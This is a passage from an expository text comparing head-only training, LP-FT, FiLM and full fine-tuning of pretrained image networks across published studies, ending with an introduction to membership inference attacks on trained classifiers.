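The bound subtracts $\epsilon$, even though worse features ought to mean more error, because the two errors can cancel, as they did with $B \propto (1,2)$. The bound also guarantees errors only in some directions outside the span. Kumar and colleagues think it should be possible to prove this for every such direction, but they haven't proved it.

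A separate result shows that as $\epsilon$ goes to 0, the out-of-distribution loss of head-only training becomes negligible compared with that of full fine-tuning. But if the features have any error and the training inputs span the space of in-distribution inputs, full fine-tuning reaches zero in-distribution loss, while head-only training generally can't.

### Why ordinary test images can fall outside the span

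The in-distribution result requires at least as many training examples as the data has dimensions. With fewer, the training inputs can't span even the in-distribution data, so the reasoning behind the lower bound also applies to images from the same source as the training set.

Kumar and colleagues give 10,000 input dimensions, 100 features and a 5,000-dimensional training span as typical sizes. Suppose that ordinary images fill those 5,000 dimensions evenly, but only 1,000 images are available for training. These images span 1,000 dimensions, so on average 80% of a new image's squared length lies in directions absent from the training set. Full fine-tuning changes the head but leaves the features along those directions unchanged. If the features are perfect, head-only training only has to fit 100 numbers, and 100 images in general position determine them. With 5,000 images, the span covers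 all ordinary inputs and the in-distribution disadvantage of full fine-tuning disappears, though its out-of-distribution error can remain.

Real photographs vary much more in some directions than in others, so a small sample covers more of the important variation than this calculation suggests. A deep network with ReLUs also has no fixed span. The argument explains why in-distribution losses should be concentrated at small sample sizes, but it doesn't predict where the crossover is for a ResNet-50. *FACT* (2026), which chooses a small number of images to label and then fine-tunes on them, uses the same argument and acknowledges that the linear analysis is a simplification.

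### Results on ten distribution shifts

Kumar and colleagues then trained deep networks on six datasets and tested them on ten out-of-distribution sets. For ImageNet they used a vision transformer pretrained on images and captions with CLIP, and for the other datasets they used ResNet-50s pretrained with CLIP or on unlabelled images. They chose learning rates and stopping times on in-distribution validation images and used the out-of-distribution images only for testing. They also tested training only the head and then fine-tuning the whole network, a method called LP-FT (linear probing then fine-tuning).

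| Training and test images | Full fine-tuning | Head only | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six in-distribution test sets | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
| Average of ten out-of-distribution test sets | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
| DomainNet: sketches, tested on sketches | 84.5% | 89.4% | 91.6% |
| DomainNet: sketches, tested on photographs, paintings and clip art | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| CIFAR-10, tested on STL | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
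| CIFAR-10, tested on CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| Satellite images of North America, tested on North America | 56.5% | 49.1% | 51.8% |
| The same, tested on Africa and Europe | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |

Head-only training beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which their makers built to resemble the original test sets as closely as possible. Without DomainNet, the average gap between the two methods falls from 6.9 points to 5.0.

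As the theory predicts, early stopping didn't close the gap. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the out-of-distribution test images to choose the learning rate and stopping time for full fine-tuning, its average accuracy rose only to 61.3%. Head-only training reached 67.1% with its penalty chosen the same way.

The training sets range from about 20,000 images to more than a million, so a lack of data isn't the only cause of the gap. DomainNet is the only dataset where head-only training also did better in-distribution, and Kumar and colleagues suggest this is because its training set is fairly small, with about 20,000 images in 40 classes. But the satellite training set is about the same size, and full fine-tuning did better in-distribution there by more than 7 points. Feature quality is probably the bigger difference. CLIP was trained on a huge, varied collection that included sketch-like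 pictures, whereas the low accuracy of every method on the satellite images suggests weaker features.

A direct test also suggests that the benefit of freezing pretrained layers depends on the quality of their features. Kumar and colleagues used Living-17, a task of recognising 17 kinds of animal in which the out-of-distribution images show different species of each kind. When they replaced the pretrained network with an older one that was 10% less accurate on ImageNet, full fine-tuning beat training only the final layer, both in-distribution (96% to 92%) and out-of-distribution (71% to 66%).

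They also measured how far the features moved. On Living-17, full fine-tuning shifted the feature vectors of in-distribution images by 0.0188 on average and those of out-of-distribution images by 0.0167. The in-distribution features moved further in nine of ten such comparisons. However, the difference on Living-17 was only about 13%, whereas in the linear model features outside the span don't move at all. So the measurements support the direction of the effect more than its mechanism. LP-FT moved both sets of features nearly 20 times less than full fine-tuning did.

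### Training the head first

The lower bound depends on $\varphi$, the error of the starting head, which LP-FT makes small before it updates the backbone. Kumar and colleagues proved that if the pretrained features are perfect, LP-FT has zero out-of-distribution error at every step, while full fine-tuning from a random head does not. They could not prove an upper bound for imperfect features, which is the case that matters in practice because perfect features would not need fine-tuning.

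*A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) extends the argument to models that many users train jointly and then adapt to their own data. It shows that when the features are perfect, LP-FT on one user's data results in a loss across all users no higher than that of full fine-tuning.

On Living-17, Kumar and colleagues compared LP-FT with other ways of protecting the features:

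| Method | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 92.4% | 58.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 97.1% | 77.7% |
| Full fine-tuning, head's learning rate 10 times larger | 97.2% | 80.4% |
| Full fine-tuning with a penalty on distance from the pretrained backbone | 97.1% | 80.0% |
| Frozen backbone plus a trainable side network | 95.5% | 81.0% |
| Head only | 96.5% | 82.2% |
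| LP-FT | 97.8% | 82.6% |

The larger learning rate recovers some of the loss, as it does in the two-input example. LP-FT's out-of-distribution lead over head-only training is within the noise here. With two CLIP models on the same dataset, LP-FT scored slightly lower than head-only training, at 77.0% against 78.6% for a ResNet-50 and 86.1% against 87.6% for a vision transformer. Full fine-tuning scored well below both, at 67.3% for the ResNet-50 and 81.5% for the vision transformer.

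LP-FT probably helps less on a very small dataset. In the running example with 1,000 images, the head alone can probably fit all of them. Under squared loss, the second stage would then have no gradient, and LP-FT would be the same as head-only training. Cross-entropy still changes the backbone, but the longer the head has trained, the smaller the change.

The length of the first stage, when only the head is trained, therefore controls how much the features adapt. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) tracks the features of networks whose heads had trained for different numbers of passes through the data. With no head training, the features changed greatly in length and direction, while after 32 passes they changed only mildly. When the features adapted too little, however, the clusters from different classes still overlapped and accuracy suffered.

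### The size of the head

*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) identifies another reason why LP-FT moves features so little. It uses the neural tangent kernel, which approximates training to first order around the starting weights. The kernel measures how much a training step on example $x_i$ changes the output for another input $x$.

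Write the model as $f(x) = V\phi(x) + b$, where $\phi$ is the backbone and $V$ the head's weight matrix, with starting values $\phi_0$ and $V_0$. Let $\delta_i$ be the difference between the correct label of example $i$ (1 for its class, 0 elsewhere) and the predicted probabilities. After one pass through the data with learning rate $\eta$, the approximate changes in the features and in the scores are

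$$\Delta\phi(x) = \eta\sum_i \Theta^{\phi}(x, x_i)\,V_0^\top\delta_i, \qquad \Delta f(x) = \eta\sum_i \big(P(x,x_i) + V_0\,\Theta^{\phi}(x,x_i)\,V_0^\top\big)\,\delta_i$$

Here $\Theta^\phi$ is the backbone's kernel. The term $P(x,x_i) = (\langle\phi_0(x),\phi_0(x_i)\rangle + 1)I$ comes from training the head and is the only term in head-only training.

The head appears once in the change to the features and twice in the change to the scores, so making $V_0$ 10 times larger multiplies the feature change by 10 and the backbone's contribution to the score change by 100. The network can therefore correct its remaining errors with much smaller feature changes. A well-trained head also makes $\delta_i$ smaller, which further reduces the feature change. If the backbone is linear, the formula implies the earlier result that features outside the training span don't change.

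Head-only training produces large heads because only the head can raise the scores when the backbone is frozen. Tomihari and Sato fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, on 13 text-classification datasets. On one of these, RTE, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the head's norm stayed at 0.78 after full fine-tuning but rose to 31.0 after head-only training. When they rescaled the head before the second stage, larger heads almost always led to smaller feature changes.

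A large head also makes a classifier overconfident. The maximum calibration error is the biggest gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. On RTE it was 64.0% for LP-FT and 53.1% for full fine-tuning. Temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by a constant fitted on validation data, cut these to 13.9% and 25.9% without changing the predicted classes. The average gap was similar for the two methods, both before and after scaling.

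The analysis covers only one pass through the data and assumes the network stays close to its starting point. The experiments are all on text, so they don't test whether head size matters as much for a ResNet-50 or a vision transformer.

### When LP-FT only delays the distortion

*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies a case where the pretrained features are good but incomplete. The true function is a sum of $m + 1$ ReLU units. Pretraining has found $m$ of them exactly, and fine-tuning has to find the last.

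Head-only training can't get the head right here, because it raises the weights on the known features to make up for the missing one. If the features are orthonormal, the inputs Gaussian and the data unlimited, the best head on the known features alone gives each of them a weight of $1 + 1/(\pi + m - 1)$ instead of 1, or about 1.045 when $m = 20$. All those weights have to come back down as the backbone learns the missing feature, and in LP-FT the known features can change while this happens.

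The experiment had 20 known features, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 training examples. LP-FT did well at first, then began to overfit, and its features ended up about as distorted as those from full fine-tuning. Head-only training could not get its error below a certain level. Training the backbone far more slowly than the head worked much better, as did penalising the backbone's distance from its pretrained weights, but both took substantially more passes through the data. All the methods except head-only training ended with almost no training error, so the differences between them came from which near-perfect fit each one reached.

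A slow backbone can still learn the new feature because the unused unit starts out very small. Boursier and Flammarion show that a unit's direction changes at a rate inversely proportional to its squared length. A unit a hundredth as long as the others therefore turns about 10,000 times faster under comparable gradients, and learns the new feature before the old ones have changed noticeably. They prove that in the limiting case the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the input dimension and doesn't depend on how many features pretraining found. Learning all $m+1$ features from scratch would take at least about $m$ times as many examples. The proof assumes orthonormal features, an input dimension that is large compared with $m^2$, and perfect pretraining.

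With 4,000 examples and only 21 features, the head alone can't fit the training set, so the second stage of LP-FT starts with a substantial error to remove. In a 10-shot image problem with more features than images, that error is close to zero. LP-FT may then fail in the opposite way, by never learning the missing feature.

Starting from pretrained weights can also help full fine-tuning directly. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves and Boursier, 2026) shows that, in a sparse linear regression problem, when pretraining has identified relevant inputs and their signs, gradient descent needs about as few examples as a method that has this information built in.

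### Recent tests on larger models

Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, found the opposite of the 2022 result on DomainNet. They fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K on one style of picture and tested it on the others. Of seven methods, head-only training had the lowest out-of-distribution accuracy, at 61%, and full fine-tuning had the highest, at 73%. Both figures are the highest reached at any point in training.

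The two results are compatible if the features explain the difference. Kumar and colleagues had written that ImageNet pretraining alone doesn't give high accuracy on DomainNet, and that they would not necessarily expect head-only training to do better with such features. Still, a theory that applies only when the features are "good" is hard to use unless we can tell beforehand whether they are. The 2022 paper's closest thing to a test is that the features should at least give reasonable in-distribution accuracy.

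In *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026), a comparison of models for brain recordings, the effect of full fine-tuning also depended on the pretrained model. Full fine-tuning did worse than head-only training in 28 of 109 conditions. It lowered EEGPT's accuracy in 19 of 24 conditions, with an average loss of 5.1 points across all 24, but raised CBraMod's in 19 of 25, with an average gain of 5.9 points. The paper attributes the losses to feature distortion, but its evidence is the drop in accuracy. It didn't try LP-FT, which would have tested that explanation more directly.

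Tan, Pan and colleagues (2025) come closest to the scarce-data case in *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification*. They pretrained a vision transformer without labels on three of DomainNet's six styles, then adapted it to labelled images in the same styles. Besides the usual two methods, they tried training only the head and the layer-normalisation weights, which rescale and shift the values inside the network and make up a tiny fraction of its weights.

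| Share of labelled images used | Full fine-tuning | Head only | Head and normalisation weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25.0% | 43.3% | 45.3% |
| 5% | 49.8% | 59.6% | 63.4% |
| 10% | 66.2% | 64.0% | 66.1% |
| 50% | 78.0% | 71.6% | 76.3% |

Full fine-tuning was 18 points behind head-only training with 1% of the labels, but 6 points ahead with 50%. Tan and colleagues also report that LP-FT was generally ineffective for models like these and often reduced accuracy noticeably when data was limited. This is surprising under a linear account, because a well-trained head should leave the backbone little to correct.

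The training recipe may be part of the reason. Every method used the same learning rate and number of passes through the data, and a rate that suits a small number of weights can be far too high for a whole transformer. On a dataset of textures, full fine-tuning of DINOv2, DINOv3's predecessor, scored 15.6% with all the training images, against 79.0% for head-only training. Such a large gap with the full training set looks more like failed training than distorted features. Some head-only results are also erratic. With CLIP on the same three DomainNet styles, head-only accuracy fell from 92.3% with 5% of the labels to 50.4% with 10%.

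Later work on making fine-tuned models robust has used other ways of staying near the pretrained weights. WiSE-FT, for example, fully fine-tunes the image encoder and then averages its weights with the original ones. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that, for a CLIP vision transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet, this averaging raised mean accuracy over four shifted test sets from 59.1% to 64.4% and ImageNet accuracy from 81.3% to 81.7%.

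## Measured comparisons of freezing and fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning beat head-only training in most of the larger published comparisons, including some with only a few hundred training images. Head-only training tends to win when there are only a few images per class and the frozen features already separate the classes well. The studies also differ in pretraining data, training recipe and how the researchers chose settings, so it takes care to work out why one method did better.

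### Sixteen networks on twelve datasets

Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, adapted 16 convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet to each of 12 datasets with 2,040 to 75,750 training images. For head-only training, they fitted a logistic regression to the frozen features and used validation images to choose the strength of its weight penalty from 45 values. For full fine-tuning, they trained for 20,000 steps with 256 images per batch. They tried all 56 combinations of seven learning rates and eight weight-decay settings for each of the 192 pairings of network and dataset.

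Full fine-tuning was more accurate in 179 of the 192 pairings. Averaged over the networks, its lead was statistically significant on every dataset except Caltech-101, which has 30 training images per category. The lead was generally larger on bigger datasets but still substantial on the smallest, which has 2,040 images (20 each of 102 kinds of flower), about twice as many as in the 10-shot example.

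Kornblith and colleagues then cut the datasets down to a few images per class and repeated the comparison with one network, Inception v4, which has 41 million weights. With 47 to 800 images in total, head-only training was about as accurate as full fine-tuning or better. With more images, full fine-tuning was more accurate. The 10-shot example has 1,000 images, just above that range, which fits Tobaben and colleagues' close result.

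Head-only training may have been at a disadvantage in that small-data test. For it, Kornblith and colleagues used a publicly released copy of Inception v4, and they had found that the usual Inception training recipe produces poor frozen features. They traced this to four choices:

- leaving out the scale weights that usually follow batch normalisation
- label smoothing, which sets the training target for the correct class slightly below 100%
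- dropout, which randomly switches off features during training
- an extra classifier attached partway up the network

Together these choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point, but when only the head was trained, they lowered average accuracy on new tasks by about as much as the difference between the best and worst of the 16 networks. Full fine-tuning was much less sensitive to them, presumably because it can repair the features.

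### A score for transfer difficulty

Tobaben and colleagues summarise the gap between the two methods in one number, which they call transfer difficulty:

$$\mathrm{TD} = 100 \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{all}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{head}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{all}}}$$

Here $\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{all}}$ is the test accuracy after full fine-tuning and $\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{head}}$ is the test accuracy after head-only training. A score of 0 means that the two are equally accurate, and 50 means that head-only training reaches half the accuracy of full fine-tuning. A negative score means that head-only training is more accurate. Tobaben and colleagues call a score below 5 low, 5 to 10 medium and above 10 high. For a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K, with about 100 training images per class, the score is 1.0 for CIFAR-10 and 52.9 for SVHN.

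The measurements used VTAB-1k, a benchmark of 19 tasks with 1,000 training images each. Eleven tasks use photographs, satellite pictures or medical images, and most require identifying what is in them. The other eight require judging the layout of a scene, such as how many objects it contains, how far away an object is or which way it is turned.

They tested a third method, FiLM, which trains the head and a tiny part of the backbone. The table gives average test accuracy without privacy protection for all 19 tasks, then separately for the easier and harder ones.

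| Tasks | Backbone | Head only | FiLM | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | ResNet-50 | 58.9% | 66.7% | 71.7% |
| All 19 | ViT-B | 59.9% | 68.9% | 71.3% |
| Ten of low or medium difficulty | ResNet-50 | 78.0% | 79.9% | 77.7% |
| Ten of low or medium difficulty | ViT-B | 82.2% | 83.9% | 84.8% |
| Nine of high difficulty | ResNet-50 | 37.8% | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Nine of high difficulty | ViT-B | 35.2% | 52.2% | 56.4% |

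Over all 19 tasks, full fine-tuning beat FiLM, and FiLM beat head-only training. For the ResNet-50, all of the gap between full fine-tuning and head-only training came from the nine hard tasks (SVHN and the eight about layout), and the two methods were level across the other ten. Head-only training was ahead on five of the seven tasks with everyday photographs. Its biggest lead was on SUN-397, 46.2% to 38.3%, where 1,000 images across 397 classes leave two or three per class.

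With the ViT-B, full fine-tuning did better on all seven. The split into easier and harder tasks is partly circular for this network, and less so for the ResNet-50, because Tobaben and colleagues scored difficulty by how much full fine-tuning improved a ViT-B.

Transfer difficulty therefore depends on both the network and the task. With 1,000 training images, CIFAR-100 scores 7.8 for the ViT-B and −3.7 for the ResNet-50. The score also varies between experiments with the same network. SVHN scores 52.9 in the benchmark but about 57 in separate runs with 100 images per class. Tobaben and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on the architecture and the training settings. Nobody can use it to choose a method in advance, because calculating it requires running both methods.

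### Training a small part of the backbone

FiLM, short for feature-wise linear modulation, rescales and shifts each feature map without changing the filters that produce it:

$$a \;\rightarrow\; \gamma\, a + \beta$$

Each map $a$ has its own pair of trainable numbers, $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Normalisation layers already contain such pairs, so Tobaben and colleagues implemented FiLM by unfreezing some of them. In the ResNet-50 they used the layer after each 3 × 3 convolution and the last one before the head. The four stages have 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks, with 64, 128, 256 and 512 maps at that point, and the last layer has 2,048. The number of trainable values is therefore

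$$2 \times (3\cdot 64 + 4\cdot 128 + 6\cdot 256 + 3\cdot 512 + 2048) = 11{,}648$$

which is less than 0.05% of the backbone. In the 10-shot example with 100 classes, FiLM raises the number of trainable weights per image only from about 205 to 217. It can strengthen a useful feature map, mute a distracting one or change how easily a map passes the next ReLU, but it can't produce a new filter.

These small adjustments made a large difference on CIFAR-100 with the ResNet-50:

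| Images per class | Head only | FiLM | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.6% | 25.8% | 28.3% |
| 5 | 56.4% | 64.8% | 51.9% |
| 10 | 62.8% | 71.8% | 59.7% |
| 25 | 69.6% | 77.6% | 71.9% |
| 100 | 75.8% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| 500 | 78.8% | 83.4% | 85.8% |

With 10 images per class, FiLM was 9 points ahead of head-only training and 12 ahead of full fine-tuning. It stayed ahead of both up to 250 images per class. FiLM, the best of the three options, keeps more than 99.9% of the backbone's weights fixed, so the running example has an option between freezing everything and freezing nothing.

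FiLM did much worse than full fine-tuning when the pretrained filters did not suit the task. On SVHN with 25 images per class, a ResNet-50 reached 28.7% accuracy with head-only training, 37.8% with FiLM and 76.1% with full fine-tuning. Rescaling features learned from objects apparently does not produce good features for digits.

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a similar method often used for transformers. It freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices, so the layer uses $W_0 + BA$. A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 weights, but if $B$ is 768 × 4 and $A$ is 4 × 768, LoRA trains only 6,144. $B$ usually starts at zero, so the network begins at its pretrained values. Unlike FiLM, LoRA can mix features in new ways, but only along a few directions. Tobaben and colleagues did not test LoRA, but they say that, in their experience, the choice between small add-ons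 of this kind doesn't greatly affect the overall trends.

Another compromise is to train whole layers, but only those near the top of the network. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting* (Gandhi and Gandhi, 2025) adapted a small object-detection model to find six kinds of fruit. Mean average precision was 67.5 when only the last layer was trained, 75.2 when training started at layer 15, and 77.3 when it started at layer 10. The study did not try training the whole network, so the best starting layer may be below 10.

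### Eight strategies on medical images

Gradual unfreezing starts by training the head and one block of layers, then adds further blocks as training goes on, either from the top down or from the bottom up. Davila, Colan and Hasegawa (2024), in *Comparison of fine-tuning strategies for transfer learning in medical image classification*, tested both orders and five other alternatives to full fine-tuning. They ran the tests on eight medical datasets with a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and a VGG-19, all pretrained on ImageNet. The datasets had 360 to 64,540 training images and covered X-rays, brain scans, tissue slides, skin photographs and surgical video.

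The table counts how often each strategy beat full fine-tuning over the 24 combinations of dataset and network, using one main score per dataset.

| Strategy | Better | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 3 | 1 | 20 |
| Unfreeze from the top down | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Unfreeze from the bottom up | 7 | 1 | 16 |
| Head first, then everything (LP-FT) | 13 | 3 | 8 |
| Penalty on the squared distance from the pretrained weights (L2-SP) | 8 | 3 | 13 |
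| Penalty on the absolute distance (L1-SP) | 9 | 2 | 13 |
| Higher learning rate for layers with relatively large gradients | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Many of these differences are smaller than the variation between the three runs behind each score, so the table gives only a rough ranking. Still, head-only training was clearly worse than full fine-tuning. With the ResNet-50, its mean average precision at recognising surgical instruments was 50.2, compared with 83.6 for full fine-tuning. Even with 587 X-rays of the upper arm, it scored 79.3%, compared with 85.1%.

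LP-FT was the only alternative that beat full fine-tuning more often than it lost, but its results depended on the network. It won in 12 of 16 cases with the ResNet-50 and the DenseNet-121, but in only one of eight with the VGG-19. L2-SP did no better than full fine-tuning overall, despite much better results in early tests on ordinary photographs.

Head-only training of a ResNet-50 did best on ISIC 2020, a set of 32,701 skin images of which 1.8% show melanoma. It reached an AUC of 85.4, compared with 73.5 for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning had the higher plain accuracy, 98.0%, but always answering "benign" would score about 98.2%. The dataset is large but has only 584 melanomas, which may be why freezing helped the ResNet-50. But the VGG-19 did better with full fine-tuning, reaching an AUC of 83.2 compared with 70.2 for head-only training.

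The smallest dataset, BACH, has 360 tissue slides for training and only 40 for evaluation, so each evaluation slide accounts for 2.5 percentage points. With the DenseNet-121, head-only training scored 70.0% on BACH and full fine-tuning scored 67.5%, an average difference of one slide.

### Thirty images, and newer backbones

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a textbook Birchfield wrote largely with an AI model, includes a test with far less data. The task was to tell cats from trucks, with 15 training images of each. The backbone was a small convolutional network pretrained on 600 pictures of aeroplanes and cars. Over eight runs, the average test accuracy was 63.6% when training from scratch, 69.5% with the backbone frozen and 76.7% with full fine-tuning, which used a learning rate about 30 times smaller for the backbone than for the head.

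Freezing did worse than fine-tuning even with 30 images, probably because features learned from aeroplanes and cars are of little use for recognising cats. When Birchfield replaced the small backbone with a frozen ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, a new linear head reached 98.1% on the same 30 images. He points out that part of this gain is unfair, since ImageNet includes cats and several kinds of vehicle. He did not report a fine-tuned ResNet-18, so the test doesn't show whether freezing or fine-tuning is better for a strong backbone.

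Results for current backbones are also inconclusive. Meta's DINOv3 team found frozen features good enough, which is a weaker claim than that they beat fine-tuned ones. In DomainNet tests by Tan and colleagues, head-only training did better with fewer labels and full fine-tuning did better with more, so recent pretraining methods can show the same crossover as the older networks.

| Study | Training images | Backbone | Result |
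|---|---|---|---|
| Kornblith and colleagues | 2,040 to 75,750 | 16 ImageNet networks | full fine-tuning ahead in 179 of 192 pairings |
| Kornblith and colleagues | 47 to 800 | Inception v4 | head-only training level or ahead |
| Tobaben and colleagues | 1,000, ten easier tasks | ResNet-50 | the two level, FiLM slightly ahead |
| Tobaben and colleagues | 1,000, ten easier tasks | ViT-B | full fine-tuning ahead by 2.5 points |
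| Tobaben and colleagues | 1,000, nine harder tasks | ResNet-50 and ViT-B | full fine-tuning ahead by 27 and 21 points |
| Davila and colleagues | 360 to 64,540, medical | three ImageNet networks | full fine-tuning ahead in 20 of 24 combinations |
| Birchfield | 30 | small network pretrained on 600 images | full fine-tuning ahead by 7 points |
| Tan and colleagues | 1% to 50% of DomainNet labels | vision transformer pretrained without labels | head-only training ahead up to 5%, full fine-tuning from 10% |

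### Why the results differ

The number of images can't explain the results in this table, because head-only training did worse than fine-tuning with 30 images but better with several hundred. The studies differ in four other ways.

The gap between freezing and fine-tuning depends partly on how close the target task is to the pretraining data, and closeness depends more on what the labels describe than on how the images look. In tests by Tobaben and colleagues, a frozen ResNet-50 reached 94.3% on satellite images of land use, compared with 96.0% for full fine-tuning, although satellite images look little like ordinary photographs. On SVHN, which consists of ordinary photographs, the frozen network reached 41.9% and full fine-tuning 88.5%. The gap was largest on dSprites, where the task is to locate a simple shape in the image. The frozen network scored 18.9% there and full fine-tuning 89.1%.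 A network that learned to name objects wherever they appear has probably discarded most of the information about position, so a new head can't recover it.

The target dataset's labels can also be finer than those used in pretraining. Kornblith and colleagues note that ImageNet has more car photographs than Stanford Cars, 12,455 against 8,144, but divides them into only 10 classes, while Stanford Cars has 196 classes defined by make, model and year. Pretraining helped little on Stanford Cars even as a starting point, as Inception v4 reached 93.3% accuracy after fine-tuning and 92.7% when trained from scratch.

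Results on flower images also differed between studies. Full fine-tuning gave substantial gains in the Kornblith study, whose networks were pretrained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which include few flowers. Tobaben and colleagues used a ResNet-50 pretrained on the much larger ImageNet-21K. Its frozen features reached 98.4% accuracy with only 1,000 flower images, and full fine-tuning lowered that to 95.8%. ImageNet-21K probably includes many more flowers, which may explain the difference, but the two studies also used different training recipes.

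Feature quality matters too, but better features don't always favour freezing, because they can also give fine-tuning a better starting point. Replacing the ResNet-50 with a ViT-B, both pretrained on ImageNet-21K, raised head-only accuracy on the ten easier tasks by about 4 points and full fine-tuning accuracy by about 7. The case for freezing depends on whether the features lack something that the target images could teach, and a network's accuracy on ImageNet is a poor guide to that.

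The learning rate mostly affects full fine-tuning. Kornblith and colleagues searched rates across a thousandfold range, while Davila and colleagues tried three. Tobaben and colleagues tuned one constant rate for each run and used a different optimiser for full fine-tuning than for the other two methods. A single rate rarely suits both a new head and a pretrained backbone, which could account for some of the poor 10-shot results for the ResNet-50. Birchfield gave the backbone a smaller rate than the head, and warns that a larger backbone rate would overfit the 30 images. He leaves the test with equal rates as an exercise, so his results don't show how much the smaller rate helped.

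Choosing these settings is hard with little data. Kornblith and colleagues warn that they tuned their small-subset runs on a large validation set, which someone with only 300 labelled images wouldn't have. This probably helped full fine-tuning more than head-only training, because full fine-tuning has more settings to get wrong, so the good results of head-only training in that test are even more convincing.

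Tobaben and colleagues used a more realistic procedure. They held back 30% of the target images for validation, tried 20 settings and then trained the final model on all the images. In the 10-shot example, the validation set has 300 images. A model with a true accuracy of 60% will typically score within about 3 points of that on 300 images. If the errors were independent, a setting whose true accuracy is 4 points lower than another's would therefore still score higher about one time in six. The comparison is somewhat more reliable because all the settings are scored on the same images.

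With 10 images per class on SVHN, only 30 images remain for validation, and the typical error in validation accuracy is about 9 points. With one image per class, the procedure fails because every validation image belongs to a class with no training image. The settings for the 1-shot results were therefore close to arbitrary, and I would give little weight to full fine-tuning's small lead in the first row of the CIFAR-100 table.

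Poor tuning probably hurts head-only training less than full fine-tuning, which may be much of the reason head-only training's 10-shot results varied so much less between runs. FiLM's 10-shot results were about as steady as head-only training's, with a 95% interval of ±1.1 points.

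## How an attacker tests whether an image was in the training set

A membership inference attack tests whether a given example was in a model's training set. The attacker already has the example, so the attack reveals only that the model was trained on it, but that can still be sensitive. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) gives the case of a model trained on the records of patients with a particular disease. Anyone who finds out that a person's record was in the training set then knows that the person has the disease. Similarly, finding out that a scan was used to train a model that grades lung tumours reveals that the patient has a lung tumour.

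*Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (Wu and Cao, 2025) traces this kind of attack to genomics, where Homer and colleagues showed that an attacker could tell from a database's published statistics whether a particular genome was in it.

Models also reveal general facts, for example that a visible trait often occurs with a disease. Shokri and colleagues exclude these facts because they apply to everyone in the population, including people outside the training set. Membership inference measures the extra risk a person takes on by letting someone train on their data.

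### What the attacker sees and knows

The attacker can usually send an image to the model and read the probability it assigns to each class. The attacker also knows the image's correct label but can't inspect the weights. Access to the weights would help only a little, because the attacker can compute an example's loss from the probabilities, and Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) note in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* that the loss is the strongest single predictor of membership.

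Strong attacks also need background knowledge. In their 2024 paper on membership inference, Tobaben and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the distribution the training images came from, the size of the training set, the network's architecture, and the training algorithm with all its settings. Researchers often call such attacks "black-box" because the attacker does not look inside the model. Wu and Cao reserve that term for attackers who know little more than the model's answers, and point out that some attacks described as black-box assume more.

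To measure how well an attack works, researchers train a model and give the attacker a mixture of training images and new ones. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of training images that the attacker correctly identifies, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of new images that the attacker mistakes for training images.

### The correctness test

The simplest attack calls an image a member if the model classifies it correctly. Its true positive rate is then the training accuracy, and its false positive rate is the accuracy on new images. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, define an attacker's advantage as the difference between the two rates, so for this attack

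$$\text{advantage} = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR} = \text{training accuracy} - \text{test accuracy}$$

which is the generalisation gap. A model with 100% training accuracy and 60% test accuracy gives an advantage of 0.40. Those are roughly the figures for the fully fine-tuned ResNet-50 with 10 images per class, and 0.40 is also its average memorisation score.

This attack has an advantage of 0.40, but its positive results are unreliable. It identifies every training image but also wrongly labels 60% of other images as training images. If 1% of the tested images were in the training set, fewer than 2% of its positive results would be correct. The attack is much better at ruling images out, since a model with perfect training accuracy can't have trained on an image that it gets wrong.

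Yeom and colleagues conclude that overfitting is enough for a model to leak membership. They also prove that it isn't necessary, using a training algorithm designed to leak membership. For every training image, the algorithm uses secret keys to compute a few random-looking inputs, each with a random-looking label, and makes the model return those labels. An attacker with the same keys computes the same inputs from a suspect image and checks the model's answers. With 100 classes and three such checks, an image that wasn't in the training set would pass all of them by luck about once in a million. This hardly changes the model's answers to ordinary images or its generalisation gap. When Yeom and colleagues trained convolutional networks in this way, the attacker could recover membership and the networks lost very little accuracy.

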